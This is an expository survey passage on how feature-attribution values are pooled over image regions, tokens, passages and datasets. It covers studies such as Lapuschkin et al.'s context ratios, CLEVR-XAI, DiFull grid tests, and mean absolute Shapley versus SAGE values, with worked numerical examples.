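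Tětková and colleagues recommend one common scale for a set of heatmaps. They set it by the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, so that a few extreme pixels don't make everything else look pale. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) likewise uses one colour scale for all its panels. A common scale makes pictures comparable, but totals should still come from the original values, since all values beyond the end of the scale get the same colour.

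*FrugalPrompt* (2025) shortens prompts by keeping only the most important tokens. It rescales the scores within each sentence to run from 0 to 1 and then ranks all tokens of the document together, so the top token of an irrelevant sentence gets the same score as the top token of the most important one. This kind of rescaling also moves the zero point. For example, scores of −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and their total rises from 0 to 1.5.

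### Models with one output per pixel

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as "road" or "vegetation". It therefore has a separate score for each output pixel, and an explanation needs a value for each pair of input position and output pixel. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, extend conservation to this case. If L(i, o) is the contribution of input position i to the score y(o) of output pixel o, they require

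Σᵢ L(i, o) = y(o) for every output pixel o

To explain a whole region of the output, one adds up the contributions over its pixels as well. Here is an invented example with three input positions and two output pixels:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output pixel 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Output pixel 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The bottom row is the heatmap for the region, and it sums to 7, the total of the two scores. The requirement is stricter, since each score's own row must also sum to that score. If those rows summed to 6 and 1 instead of 5 and 2, the total would still be 7, but neither score would be explained correctly.

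Summing over outputs can also hide opposing effects. Input 1 supports one output pixel and opposes the other, but its combined value of 3 doesn't show this. The total also grows with the number of output pixels, so a road gets a larger total than a traffic light even if the model gives both the same score per pixel. Dividing each total by its number of output pixels makes the two comparable.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues show algebraically that several popular methods violate the requirement. Most of these are variants of class activation mapping (CAM), which multiplies the activations in one layer by weights and adds up the results. Grad-CAM, a well-known variant, averages the gradient over all positions before multiplying. Suppose a channel has activations of 2 and 0 at two positions, with gradients of 0 and 4. Multiplying position by position gives 0 and 0, but multiplying by the average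 gradient of 2 gives 4 and 0, so the first position gets a value of 4 even though its gradient is zero. In a street scene, the segmentation version of Grad-CAM showed nearly every pixel contributing to the class "road marks".

Using the gradient at each position produced a more plausible map, but its values are not guaranteed to add up to the score. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute this to the max-pooling and concatenation layers in their network. These layers don't cause the mismatch by themselves, since doubling their inputs doubles their outputs. More likely causes are biases and connections that bypass the layer under study, so that its activations account for only part of the score.

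Many of these methods also set negative values to zero. If the contributions are 4, 1 and −3, the score is 2, but the clipped map sums to 5. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues conclude that one can't use such maps to compare models, and they examine activations and weights directly instead. They don't measure how far the sums are from the scores, so their results don't show which failing method comes closest.

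Language models also have many outputs, one for each token of the answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) sums each input token's scores over all the output tokens being explained. As with the road and the traffic light, these totals tend to grow with the length of the answer.

### From embeddings to words

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and many attribution methods return a value for each number. People usually add up a token's values, as they do with colour channels. In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) build their method around this sum. They run a model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest masked, and divide the difference in the response's log-probability among the masked tokens.

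The method replaces the derivative at each step of the calculation with the slope between the two runs. If an activation rises from 2 to 5 and the step's output rises from 1 to 7, the slope is 2. Multiplying this slope by the activation's change of 3 gives exactly the output's change of 6. When a step multiplies two quantities that both changed, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. Each step accounts for the full change in its output, so the token scores sum to the measured difference.

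The scores are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a total of 0.69 nats corresponds to doubling the response's probability. Liang and colleagues write that the scores keep their meaning when summed over sentences or passages. This is true in the sense of the merging test, because grouping the masked tokens changes neither of the two runs. But masking one sentence alone wouldn't necessarily change the log-probability by that sentence's total, because the reference run masks all the tokens of interest together.

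Words raise a smaller difficulty because models often split them into several tokens. *DePass* (2025) computes token scores that sum exactly to the model's output score, so a word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. To make word scores comparable between models that split text differently, *ABLE* (2026) divides each token's score equally among its characters, then adds up the character scores in each word, counting a space as part of the word before it. For example, each character in a six-character token with a score of 0.6 gets 0.1. This preserves the total, although the equal division is only a convention when a token spans two words.

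### Passage length

Many small values can add up to a large total in a long passage, just as they can in a large image region. Two papers therefore use means. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) averages the token scores in each passage. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) measures how much one sentence influenced another by averaging over all pairs of tokens in the two sentences.

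But a mean penalises a long passage that contains one decisive phrase. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) demonstrates this for a related task, tracing a model's behaviour to documents in its training data. In one experiment, averaging over all tokens found only 1% of the relevant documents. Averaging over the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document found 30%, and changing the loss function as well found all of them. With the standard loss, however, averaging over the top tokens improved most of the methods tested only slightly. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) counts tokens instead. Its method cites a document for a statement if enough of the statement's tokens score highly for that document, and the number required depends on the statement's length.

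Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, choose a compromise between total and mean. They split the reasoning that a model writes before its answer into segments and score each segment of N tokens by

strength = Σ |IG| / √N

where IG is a token's Integrated Gradients value for the correct answer. They use absolute values because a wrong attempt can have negative values and still lead the model towards the solution. The square root is meant to prevent a bias towards long segments, but it removes only part of it. If all tokens have values of the same size, a segment of 400 tokens has four times the absolute sum of a segment of 100, and still twice the strength. Dividing by √N would suit signed sums of random noise, which do grow with the square root of the length.

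The segments that Wang and colleagues select as important make up about 33% of all segments but 45% of the tokens, so they are on average about 1.7 times as long as the rest. Wang and colleagues say this is because unimportant segments are often repetitions or break off early. Their formula for correcting for length may also contribute, but they report no comparison with other corrections.

Their second measure, consistency, is the absolute value of the sum divided by the sum of the absolute values. For values of +3, −2 and 0 it is 1/5, and if all values have the same sign it is 1. They exclude segments that score above 0.8 as probably shallow. This measure depends on length too. A single token always scores 1, while 100 tokens of equal size and random sign score about 0.08 on average.

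They tested absolute against signed values by training a small model only on the highest-scoring 45% of tokens. When the model always chose its most likely next token, absolute values gave an average accuracy of 46.1% and signed values 45.2%. When it sampled its answers, the figures were 50.8% and 50.3%, but training on randomly chosen segments also reached 50.8%. The advantage of absolute values is small, and it concerns which text is useful for training rather than which total is correct.

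Liang and colleagues account for sentence length by limiting how much text they select. To find the sentences that support an answer, they rank sentences by the sum of their positive token scores and select from the top until they reach 30% of the text. A long sentence can still rank high by accumulating small scores, but it uses up more of the 30%. On 48 questions that require combining several facts, this method found all the supporting sentences for 85% of the questions with one model and 96% with another. They don't report results for signed sums or means.

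For speech models, pooling attribution values may not be enough to make explanations consistent. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained nine versions of a speech model for each of several tasks, changing only the random seed, to check whether attribution methods highlighted the same parts of a recording in every version. They added up the values within 20-millisecond frames, but averaged them within words because words differ in length. Neither step made the explanations noticeably more consistent. For tasks that depend on particular words, such as recognising a spoken command, they got much more consistent results by altering whole words in the recording and measuring how the output changed.

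## Region totals as measurements, and tests with known answers

Researchers often use region totals to find out what a model relies on, for example whether it recognises a boat by its hull or by the water around it. The total is then a measurement of the model, and the attribution method is the measuring instrument. Such measurements have produced some striking findings, but these are only as reliable as the attribution method used.

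### Relevance inside and outside a box

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs showing objects from 20 categories. Each labelled object has a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where it is. They computed LRP relevances and compared the mean relevance outside the box with the mean inside:

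μ = (Σ R_q / N_out) / (Σ R_p / N_in)

Here q runs over the N_out pixels outside the box and p over the N_in pixels inside. A map with the same positive value everywhere gives μ = 1, and a higher ratio indicates that the classifier uses more context. These are the results for eight of the categories, with the mean over all 20:

| Category | Fisher vectors | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
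| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Mean of 20 categories | 0.43 | 0.30 |

For boats, the Fisher vector classifier had more relevance per pixel outside the bounding box than inside, mostly on the water below the boat. This was hard to tell from its average precision on boats, which was 71% against 77% for the neural network, a much smaller gap than for sheep or birds. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water.

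Their conclusion that neural networks ignore context is stronger than their results justify. The network had the higher ratio in eight of the 20 categories, including chairs and sofas. Even when the ratio is below 1, most of the relevance can lie outside the box. If a box covers 30% of the image, the network's ratio of 0.68 for chairs means that 61% of the relevance lies outside it. For aeroplanes, the same calculation gives 17%.

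Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the ratio is rarely exact, because a box does not follow the object's outline. A box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky, and relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane. The ratios for neural networks were also higher on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, and inspecting the images suggested that this was because many ImageNet boxes cover much less of the object. Differences in ratios between collections can therefore reflect how annotators drew the boxes as much as how the models behave.

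Another problem is that the formula sums signed relevances, although the text refers to positive relevance. In one picture of sheep, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap had positive relevance on the grass and negative relevance on a human face. Both regions are context, but their relevances offset each other in the sum, which lowers the ratio. The Fisher vector heatmaps also come from the stabilised LRP rule, so their relevances don't sum exactly to the score.

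The ratio can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on something outside the object, as the horse category shows. About a fifth of the horse pictures carry a small copyright tag, and in those pictures the Fisher vector classifier relies mainly on the tag. Yet the classifier's ratio for horses is 0.40, slightly below its average. The tag covers few of the pixels outside the box, and most horse pictures don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag by looking at heatmaps and later confirmed its effect by changing the images, as their 2019 study describes. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

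### Ball, paddle and tunnel

The 2019 study also used region totals to track a network's training. In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks without further help. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a network for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each, saved a copy after every epoch, and repeated the process six times.

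They recorded a game played by a fully trained network and took 500 frames from its early phase and 500 from its late phase. Every saved copy then received the same frames. Had each copy played its own game, the early ones would never have dug a tunnel, and there would have been nothing to measure. For each frame, they computed the ratio of mean relevance to the frame's average for three regions:

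- **Ball:** a rectangle around the ball with a margin of two pixels, measured only while the ball is below the bricks.
- **Paddle:** a similar rectangle around the paddle, measured only when it doesn't overlap the ball's.
- **Tunnel:** the pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall where the bricks are gone.

Dividing by the frame's mean is necessary because better-trained networks predict higher scores, which raises all relevances.

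On average over the six runs, the ball gained relevance first, before the networks could play even moderately well. The paddle followed a few epochs later. The tunnel's relevance began to climb after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of a long-term strategy, since a tunnel helps only much later in the game.

Comparisons with other networks support this reading. In a smaller network, the ball and paddle gained relevance very early, but the tunnel never did. That network played below human level, returning about three balls out of four. Networks learn from a memory of past game situations, and the size of this memory also mattered. When it was five times as large, the tunnel gained relevance later but more abruptly, and ended up with more.

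However, the tunnel's relevance depends heavily on the choice of LRP rule. A tunnel is a gap in the wall, so its pixels are black and get relevance only because of the squared-weights rule in the lowest layer. That rule spreads each neuron's relevance over an 8-by-8-pixel patch regardless of what the patch shows, so some of the tunnel's relevance may come from neurons that respond to the bricks beside it.

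When they repeated the analysis with gradients, the heatmaps showed no response at the tunnel and a stronger response around the ball than on the ball itself. Gradients measure sensitivity, so this doesn't prove LRP wrong, but we can't tell from the heatmaps alone whether the network uses the tunnel. A more direct check would be to fill the gap with bricks in the recorded frames and see how the network's scores change.

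### Organs in CT scans

Region totals are even more useful in three dimensions, where nobody can inspect every value. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that labels each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a chest scan as one of 16 anatomical structures or as background. Explaining all 17 labels for one large scan produces on the order of a billion attribution values.

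To explain the label "aorta", for example, they add up the model's aorta scores over all the voxels it labelled as aorta and compute an attribution value for every voxel of the scan. They then calculate how much of the attribution falls on each organ:

share of organ b in label a = Σ |R| over the voxels of b / Σ |R| over all voxels

The model itself marks out the organ regions, so the method needs no human annotation. Averaging the shares over patients gives a 17-by-17 table showing which organs the model uses to find which others.

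The model found ribs mostly from the ribs themselves, but it relied heavily on the heart and lungs to find the pulmonary vein. It used the least context for the trachea and the thyroid gland, and relied almost entirely on context for the lungs. An organ's share of the attribution isn't corrected for volume, so large organs tend to get larger shares, which may explain part of the heart's and lungs' role in finding the pulmonary vein. Volume can't explain the results for the trachea and the lungs, because the small trachea has a high share of its own attribution and the large lungs have low shares of theirs.

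However, Chrabaszcz and colleagues compute these shares with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the scan, so each one is a share of the model's total sensitivity rather than a measure of contribution. They preferred SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients partly because it did better in a correlation test similar to the one for Sensitivity-n, but its correlation on the public scans was still only 0.33, against 0.21 for Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient scored higher, at 0.38, but was less stable under noise.

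One of their applications only requires the shares to change when the model behaves differently, regardless of what the shares mean. They trained an algorithm to recognise unusual patterns of shares and applied it to 127 scans from a private collection. The scans it ranked as most unusual for the lower lobe of the right lung came from patients with severe changes in or near that lung.

### Questions about a single object

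In all three studies, nobody knows the correct total. A ratio of 1.08 for boats could mean that the classifier relies on water, or that LRP puts relevance in the wrong place. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to build a task in which the relevant region is known in advance.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek, uses computer-generated pictures of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The software that draws them also records which pixels belong to which object. A network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses among 28 answers. The paper uses 39,761 simple questions, each with exactly one target object. The network answers 98.2% of these correctly, and the test includes only those.

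Arras and colleagues use two scores. Mass accuracy is the target's share of the relevance:

mass accuracy = Σ R over the target's pixels / Σ R over all pixels

Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K pixels with the highest relevance that lie in the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target. The average target has 428 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, so a map with the same value everywhere would have an average mass accuracy of about 0.03. The last column of the table gives the share of relevance on any object, target or not, for which a uniform map would score about 0.16.

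| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Share on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, positive-only rule throughout | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM scores low partly because it starts from a map of only 7 by 7 values, each of which covers almost as many pixels as an average target. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, its mass accuracy rises to 0.29 and the gradient's rises from 0.49 to 0.82, so target size can matter as much as the choice of method.

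These are also best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and reported the one that scored highest on the simple questions. For Integrated Gradients, the best baseline was a grey image in the average colour of the training images. Mass accuracy was 0.71 with this baseline and 0.27 with the usual black one. The grey background pixels are so close to the grey baseline that they get almost no attribution. Both versions satisfy completeness, so checking the grand total would not have revealed the difference.

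The results for LRP also conflict with the merging test. The basic rule with a stabiliser passes that test but did very poorly here when applied in every layer, while the positive-only rule generally fails it but ranked near the top. A method can evidently identify the right object even though its values don't add up consistently.

### What squaring does to the score

Arras and colleagues tried ten ways to pool the three colour channels and, as with the variants, kept the best for each method. For rank accuracy, the best was always the largest absolute value among the channels. For mass accuracy, it was the sum of squares, in some cases after dropping negative values. They publish only the best results, so readers can't tell how much the choice of pooling matters.

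It probably matters a lot for mass accuracy. In the earlier example of a large faint background and a small strong object, squaring raises the object's share of the relevance from 43% to 96%:

1,000 · 0.003² / (1,000 · 0.003² + 40,000 · 0.0001²) = 0.009 / 0.0094 ≈ 0.96

The heatmap is the same in both cases. LRP's mass accuracy of 0.85 is therefore a share of squared relevance, and it doesn't mean that the target accounts for 85% of the score. The best variant of the plain gradient squares the derivative, and the pooling squares it again, so its mass accuracy of 0.49 is a share of the derivative's fourth power.

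Squaring also makes it hard to compare these results with the outside-inside ratio or the tunnel's relevance, which both use unsquared values. A high mass accuracy shows that a method's strongest values tend to lie on the right object, but it is weak evidence about faint values spread over a large area, which can dominate an ordinary sum.

### Regions that cannot matter

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) change the network so that some regions cannot affect the output, which makes the correct total for those regions zero.

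The starting point is an existing test called the grid pointing game. It puts four photographs into a 2 by 2 grid, each from a different class that the network recognises with at least 99% confidence. One then explains the score for one class and calculates the share of positive attribution that falls on the matching photograph. A uniform map scores 1/4. The test's weakness is that the network sees the whole grid. In one example, two of the photographs show different breeds of dog. Features of one dog also raise the score for the other breed, so attribution on the "wrong" dog may be correct.

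Rao and colleagues therefore propose two stricter versions:

- **DiFull** passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classifier at the end. The other three photographs have no connection to that classifier's score.
- **DiPart** passes the whole grid through the convolutional layers, as usual, but each classifier uses only the outputs above its own photograph. Since every output depends on a patch of the image, pixels just across the border can still have some influence.

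In both versions, the top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class. A method that highlights everything typical of that class will therefore highlight both, even though each classifier depends only, or almost only, on its own photograph.

They tested each method with 2,000 attributions per setting on two main networks, VGG19 and ResNet152. At the pixel level, most of the gradient-based methods did poorly in the ordinary grid game, with positive attribution nearly as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. But these methods were almost perfect in DiFull, because a pixel with no connection to the output has a gradient of zero, and multiplying that gradient by anything still gives zero.

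Grad-CAM, by contrast, did well in the ordinary game but worse in DiFull when applied at the last convolutional layer, where people normally use it. Because it averages the gradient over all positions, it gave credit to the second photograph of the same class, which could not have affected the score. Layer-CAM, a variant without this averaging, avoided the error. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the score, also did poorly, because pixels that have no influence get credit when they share a mask with pixels that matter. Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the score.

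The results for DiPart were similar to those for DiFull, differing mainly in that the gradient-based methods lost some accuracy towards the input, where the patches behind each output overlap neighbouring photographs more. Those neighbouring pixels can affect the score, so this loss is not necessarily an error.

LRP passed DiFull and was the best method in the ordinary game, but Rao and colleagues warn that its results depend strongly on the choice of rules. They also warn that two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different LRP values, so one could rebuild the DiFull network so that relevance flows into photographs that have no effect.

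DiFull is in effect a test of the dummy axiom for regions, since it requires a total of zero where there is no influence. Failing it is a clear error, but passing requires little. A map that spread all its attribution evenly over the right photograph would get a perfect score. Doubling every value in a map would not change its score, because the score is a ratio, and the same holds for mass accuracy. Checking whether a non-zero total has the right size still requires something like the removal test.

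An experiment by Rao and colleagues supports adding up values over a region. They smoothed the maps of Integrated Gradients by replacing each value with a weighted average of its surroundings, which is a weighted region total apart from a constant factor. On VGG19, with a window of 257 pixels on images 448 pixels wide, the smoothed pixel map did better in the ordinary grid game than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The game counts only positive values, and noise produces positive values everywhere in the raw map. Averaging first lets positive and negative noise cancel.

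Smoothing did not help every combination of method and network. It helped gradient times input on VGG19 but not on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, a type of layer that re-centres the signals. Rao and colleagues suggest that re-centring makes the signs of the contributions nearly random and shifts the meaningful part into the biases. A signed sum over the pixels then leaves out much of what matters.

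Neither CLEVR-XAI nor the grid tests included transformers, which need different LRP rules, so LRP's lead in both is no guarantee for them.

### When the model really uses context

Tests that reward a heatmap for lying on the object penalise accurate explanations of models that use the surroundings. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a correct map puts most of the relevance on the water and gets a low score. Researchers who assume that LRP is right would read the ratio of 1.08 for boats as a discovery about the classifier, while those who assume that the classifier uses the boat would read it as a failure of LRP.

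Arras and colleagues raise this objection against tests on ordinary photographs, citing earlier findings that classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach and label an empty green landscape a "herd of sheep". Tests based on bounding boxes cannot rule out this reliance on background.

CLEVR-XAI was designed to reduce the network's reliance on an object's surroundings. Every picture has the same background, and the objects are placed at random and often overlap, so a shape is harder to recognise from the empty space around it. As a further check, Arras and colleagues separately examined questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 overall, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 and 0.71. If the network had relied heavily on surroundings for the other questions, one would expect larger differences.

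The relevance that falls on other objects may not be a mistake. Subtracting the columns of the table shows that Integrated Gradients puts 26% of its squared relevance on other objects and only 3% on the background. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", a network has to tell it apart from the large cyan sphere next to it, and this network compares pairs of positions. The gradient's 34% on the background is harder to justify, although the network might recognise shapes partly from their shadows, which the masks leave out.

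For more complicated questions, the designers can't name a single correct region. "How many objects have the same size as the brown sphere?" involves the sphere, the objects of that size and arguably everything else in the picture. Arras and colleagues therefore define several masks, and LRP's mass accuracy rises from 0.82 with the narrowest mask to 0.96 with the mask that includes all objects.

The objection is clearest when the network answers wrongly. Asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown". The LRP heatmap highlighted a small brown cylinder, which is very probably where the answer came from. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.0, as was every other method's. Arras and colleagues exclude wrong answers for this reason, but a network can also give the right answer based on the wrong object, and the test would then give a low score to an explanation that correctly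 showed this.

Only DiFull avoids the objection completely, because its connections guarantee that the other photographs have no influence, whatever the network has learned. But the guarantee applies only to whole photographs. The classifier may rely on the dog or the lawn within the right photograph, and attributing the prediction to either passes the test. DiFull also requires a network that nobody would use in practice. DiPart is closer to an ordinary network, but influence can cross the borders between photographs, so the correct total for a neighbouring photograph is not exactly zero.

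## Totals over a dataset: what is being divided

A context ratio for boats or an organ's share in a set of scans describes many samples at once, so calculating it requires combining attribution values across samples as well as pixels. Within one sample, conservation determines what the values add up to. A sum over a whole dataset has a clear meaning only if we can name the quantity being divided.

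### Adding up predictions

The simplest candidate is the sum of the predictions. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, treat a dataset of N samples as one large input with the output

g(x₁, …, x_N) = Σₙ f(xₙ)

If each sample has d features, the explanation of g is a table with N rows and d columns. Under a conserving method such as LRP, the entries sum approximately to g. Relevance pooling sorts the rows into clusters of samples and the columns into groups of features, then adds up the entries in each block. As long as every row belongs to exactly one cluster and every column to exactly one group, the block totals still sum approximately to g.

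The bicycle model from earlier predicts 600 rentals for a baseline day with 10 degrees and 15 km/h of wind, adds 50 for each extra degree and subtracts 12 for each extra km/h. Here are its contributions for four invented days:

| Day | Weather | Temperature | Wind | Predicted rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 °C, 25 km/h | +500 | −120 | 980 |
| 2 | 14 °C, 15 km/h | +200 | 0 | 800 |
| 3 | 2 °C, 30 km/h | −400 | −180 | 20 |
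| 4 | 6 °C, 10 km/h | −200 | +60 | 460 |
| Sum | | +100 | −240 | 2,260 |

Four baseline days would bring 2,400 rentals. The contributions sum to −140, exactly the shortfall from that total. These totals are easy to interpret because the company already tracks rentals over four days. Pooling by cluster shows that temperature contributes +700 on the two warm days and −600 on the two cold ones, while wind contributes −120 in each cluster. For an image classifier, the total is harder to interpret because few people have a use for the sum of 10,000 "boat" scores, though dividing by 10,000 at least gives the average score.

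Samek and colleagues demonstrate pooling on a small neural network that predicts the compressive strength of concrete. They used the k-means algorithm to group similar samples into three clusters, and split the features into two sets, the concrete's age and its composition. This reduces the whole table to six numbers. Most of the distinguishing factors, age above all, contributed negatively to the predicted strength, but in one cluster the composition contributed positively. Samek and colleagues conclude that a typical age and composition make concrete strong, while unusually high or low values tend to explain weakness.

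The six totals alone can't support the part about high and low values, because a negative total for age doesn't show whether the young samples, the old ones or both lowered it. The same review also plots the explanations of individual samples, with similar ones close together. In that plot, low age appears as a typical reason for predicting low strength, as one would expect, since concrete takes time to harden.

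### When contributions cancel

Suppose a feature has an attribution value of +2 in one sample and −2 in another. Its signed mean is 0, because its contributions cancel when the two predictions are summed, and its mean absolute value is 2, because its contribution to each prediction has magnitude 2.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both numbers to choose which channels and time points of a dataset to keep. The absolute value of the signed mean is higher for features that push the output in a consistent direction, while the mean of the absolute values identifies the most active features regardless of direction. Reporting how often the signs agree is another way to detect cancellation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports each feature's signed mean over 2,000 samples, along with the fraction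 of samples that share the majority sign. In the example with +2 and −2, this fraction is one half, the lowest possible when no value is zero.

With Shapley values, the signed mean often fails for a more basic reason: the total to be divided among the features is zero. Software commonly uses the average prediction over a dataset as the baseline output, so by conservation the values for one sample sum to its prediction minus that average. These differences cancel when averaged over the same dataset, so the signed means of all the features sum to zero, however good or bad the model is. In a linear model, the signed mean of each feature is zero.

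### What the mean absolute Shapley value measures

The usual way out is to drop the signs, as in SHAP's bar charts:

Iⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ |φⱼ(xₙ)|

where φⱼ(xₙ) is the Shapley value of feature j in sample n. This is the average size of the feature's contribution, in the unit of the output. For the four days it is 325 rentals for temperature and 90 for wind. The two bars sum to 415, which is neither the average prediction of 565 nor the average difference from the baseline day, −35. One could rescale the bars and report that temperature accounts for 78% of the total, but this would be a percentage of 415, a number with no other meaning.

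Mean absolute values combine correctly across samples. For example, SHAP can draw separate bars for men and women, and their average, weighted by group size, is the overall bar. Mean absolute values don't combine correctly across features, because absolute values fail the merging test whenever two features have attributions of opposite sign.

A bar also doesn't show whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a feature can have the longest bar but a slope of zero in the best linear approximation to the model. In their example, the model contains the square of a symmetric feature, so high and low values raise the output equally. Similarly, both heat and cold raise electricity demand. They therefore print the slope, its uncertainty and the quality of the linear fit next to each bar.

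A short bar does not prove that the model ignores a feature. Researchers often discard features with a small mean absolute Shapley value, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero in every sample even though the output depends on it. An example with two features is small enough to check by hand. Let x₁ be a whole number from 1 to 4, each equally common, and let x₂ be 0 when x₁ is 1 or 2, and 1 when x₁ is 3 or 4. On these data the model returns 1 if x₁ is odd and −1 if it is even. On combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 1, it returns −3 for odd x₁ and 3 for even x₁.

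Now take the sample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and fill in missing features at random from the data, as the most common version of SHAP does:

- With neither feature known, the average output is 0.
- With only x₁ known, it is the mean of 1 and −3, which is −1.
- With only x₂ known, it is 0.
- With both known, it is 1.

Adding x₁ first changes the output by −1, and adding it second changes the output by +1, so the Shapley value of x₁ is 0. The same happens in the other three samples. x₂ therefore gets all the credit, although on its own it carries no information about the output.

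The problem arises because the method evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values, so that these combinations also count as samples. They prove that a feature whose Shapley value is zero on every such combination has no effect on the output, and that a small average justifies dropping the feature. In the example, shuffling raises the mean absolute Shapley value of x₁ from 0 to 1 once all eight combinations are equally common. Exact masking requires a contrived model (they constructed theirs with a linear programme), but shuffling takes almost no computation.

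### Dividing accuracy

A signed mean becomes informative again if the true answers enter the calculation. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, explain the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class of each sample, and then average the signed values. The averages sum to

(average probability of the correct class) − (the same average after pairing labels with predictions at random)

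The first term is the accuracy of drawing each answer at random from the predicted probabilities, which differs from the accuracy of always choosing the most likely class. The second is the accuracy without any information from the features. In the census data, 76% of people fall into one income class and 24% into the other. If the model's average probabilities match these shares, the second term is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%. The attribution values divide the difference between the two terms among the features.

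The same total can be divided in different ways. Ordinary Shapley values attributed a fairly small part of this model's accuracy to a person's sex. Frye and colleagues also calculated values with the same sum by averaging only over the orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, since these four can influence the others but not the reverse. Sex then received the largest value, about 3% of accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

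### Dividing the reduction in error

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, divides the model's reduction in loss. A loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared error. For a set S of features, let

v(S) = (average loss of the mean prediction) − (average loss when the model knows only the features in S)

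The SAGE values are the Shapley values of v, so they sum to the model's total improvement over always giving its mean prediction. Dividing the loss reduction in each sample among the features and taking the signed mean across samples gives the same values. Cancellation between samples is appropriate because a feature that reduces the error in one sample and increases it equally in another hasn't improved the model's average performance.

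A badly trained model shows how SAGE values differ from mean absolute Shapley values. Suppose the target is y = x₁, x₂ is pure noise, and each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model returns x₁ + 2x₂. The mean absolute Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so the noise ranks first in a bar chart. SAGE with squared error starts from the mean prediction of 0, which has an average loss of 1. Knowing only x₁ reduces the loss to 0, knowing only x₂ raises it to 5, and knowing both gives 4. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives SAGE values of +1 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. They sum to −3 because the model's loss is 3 higher than that of the mean prediction.

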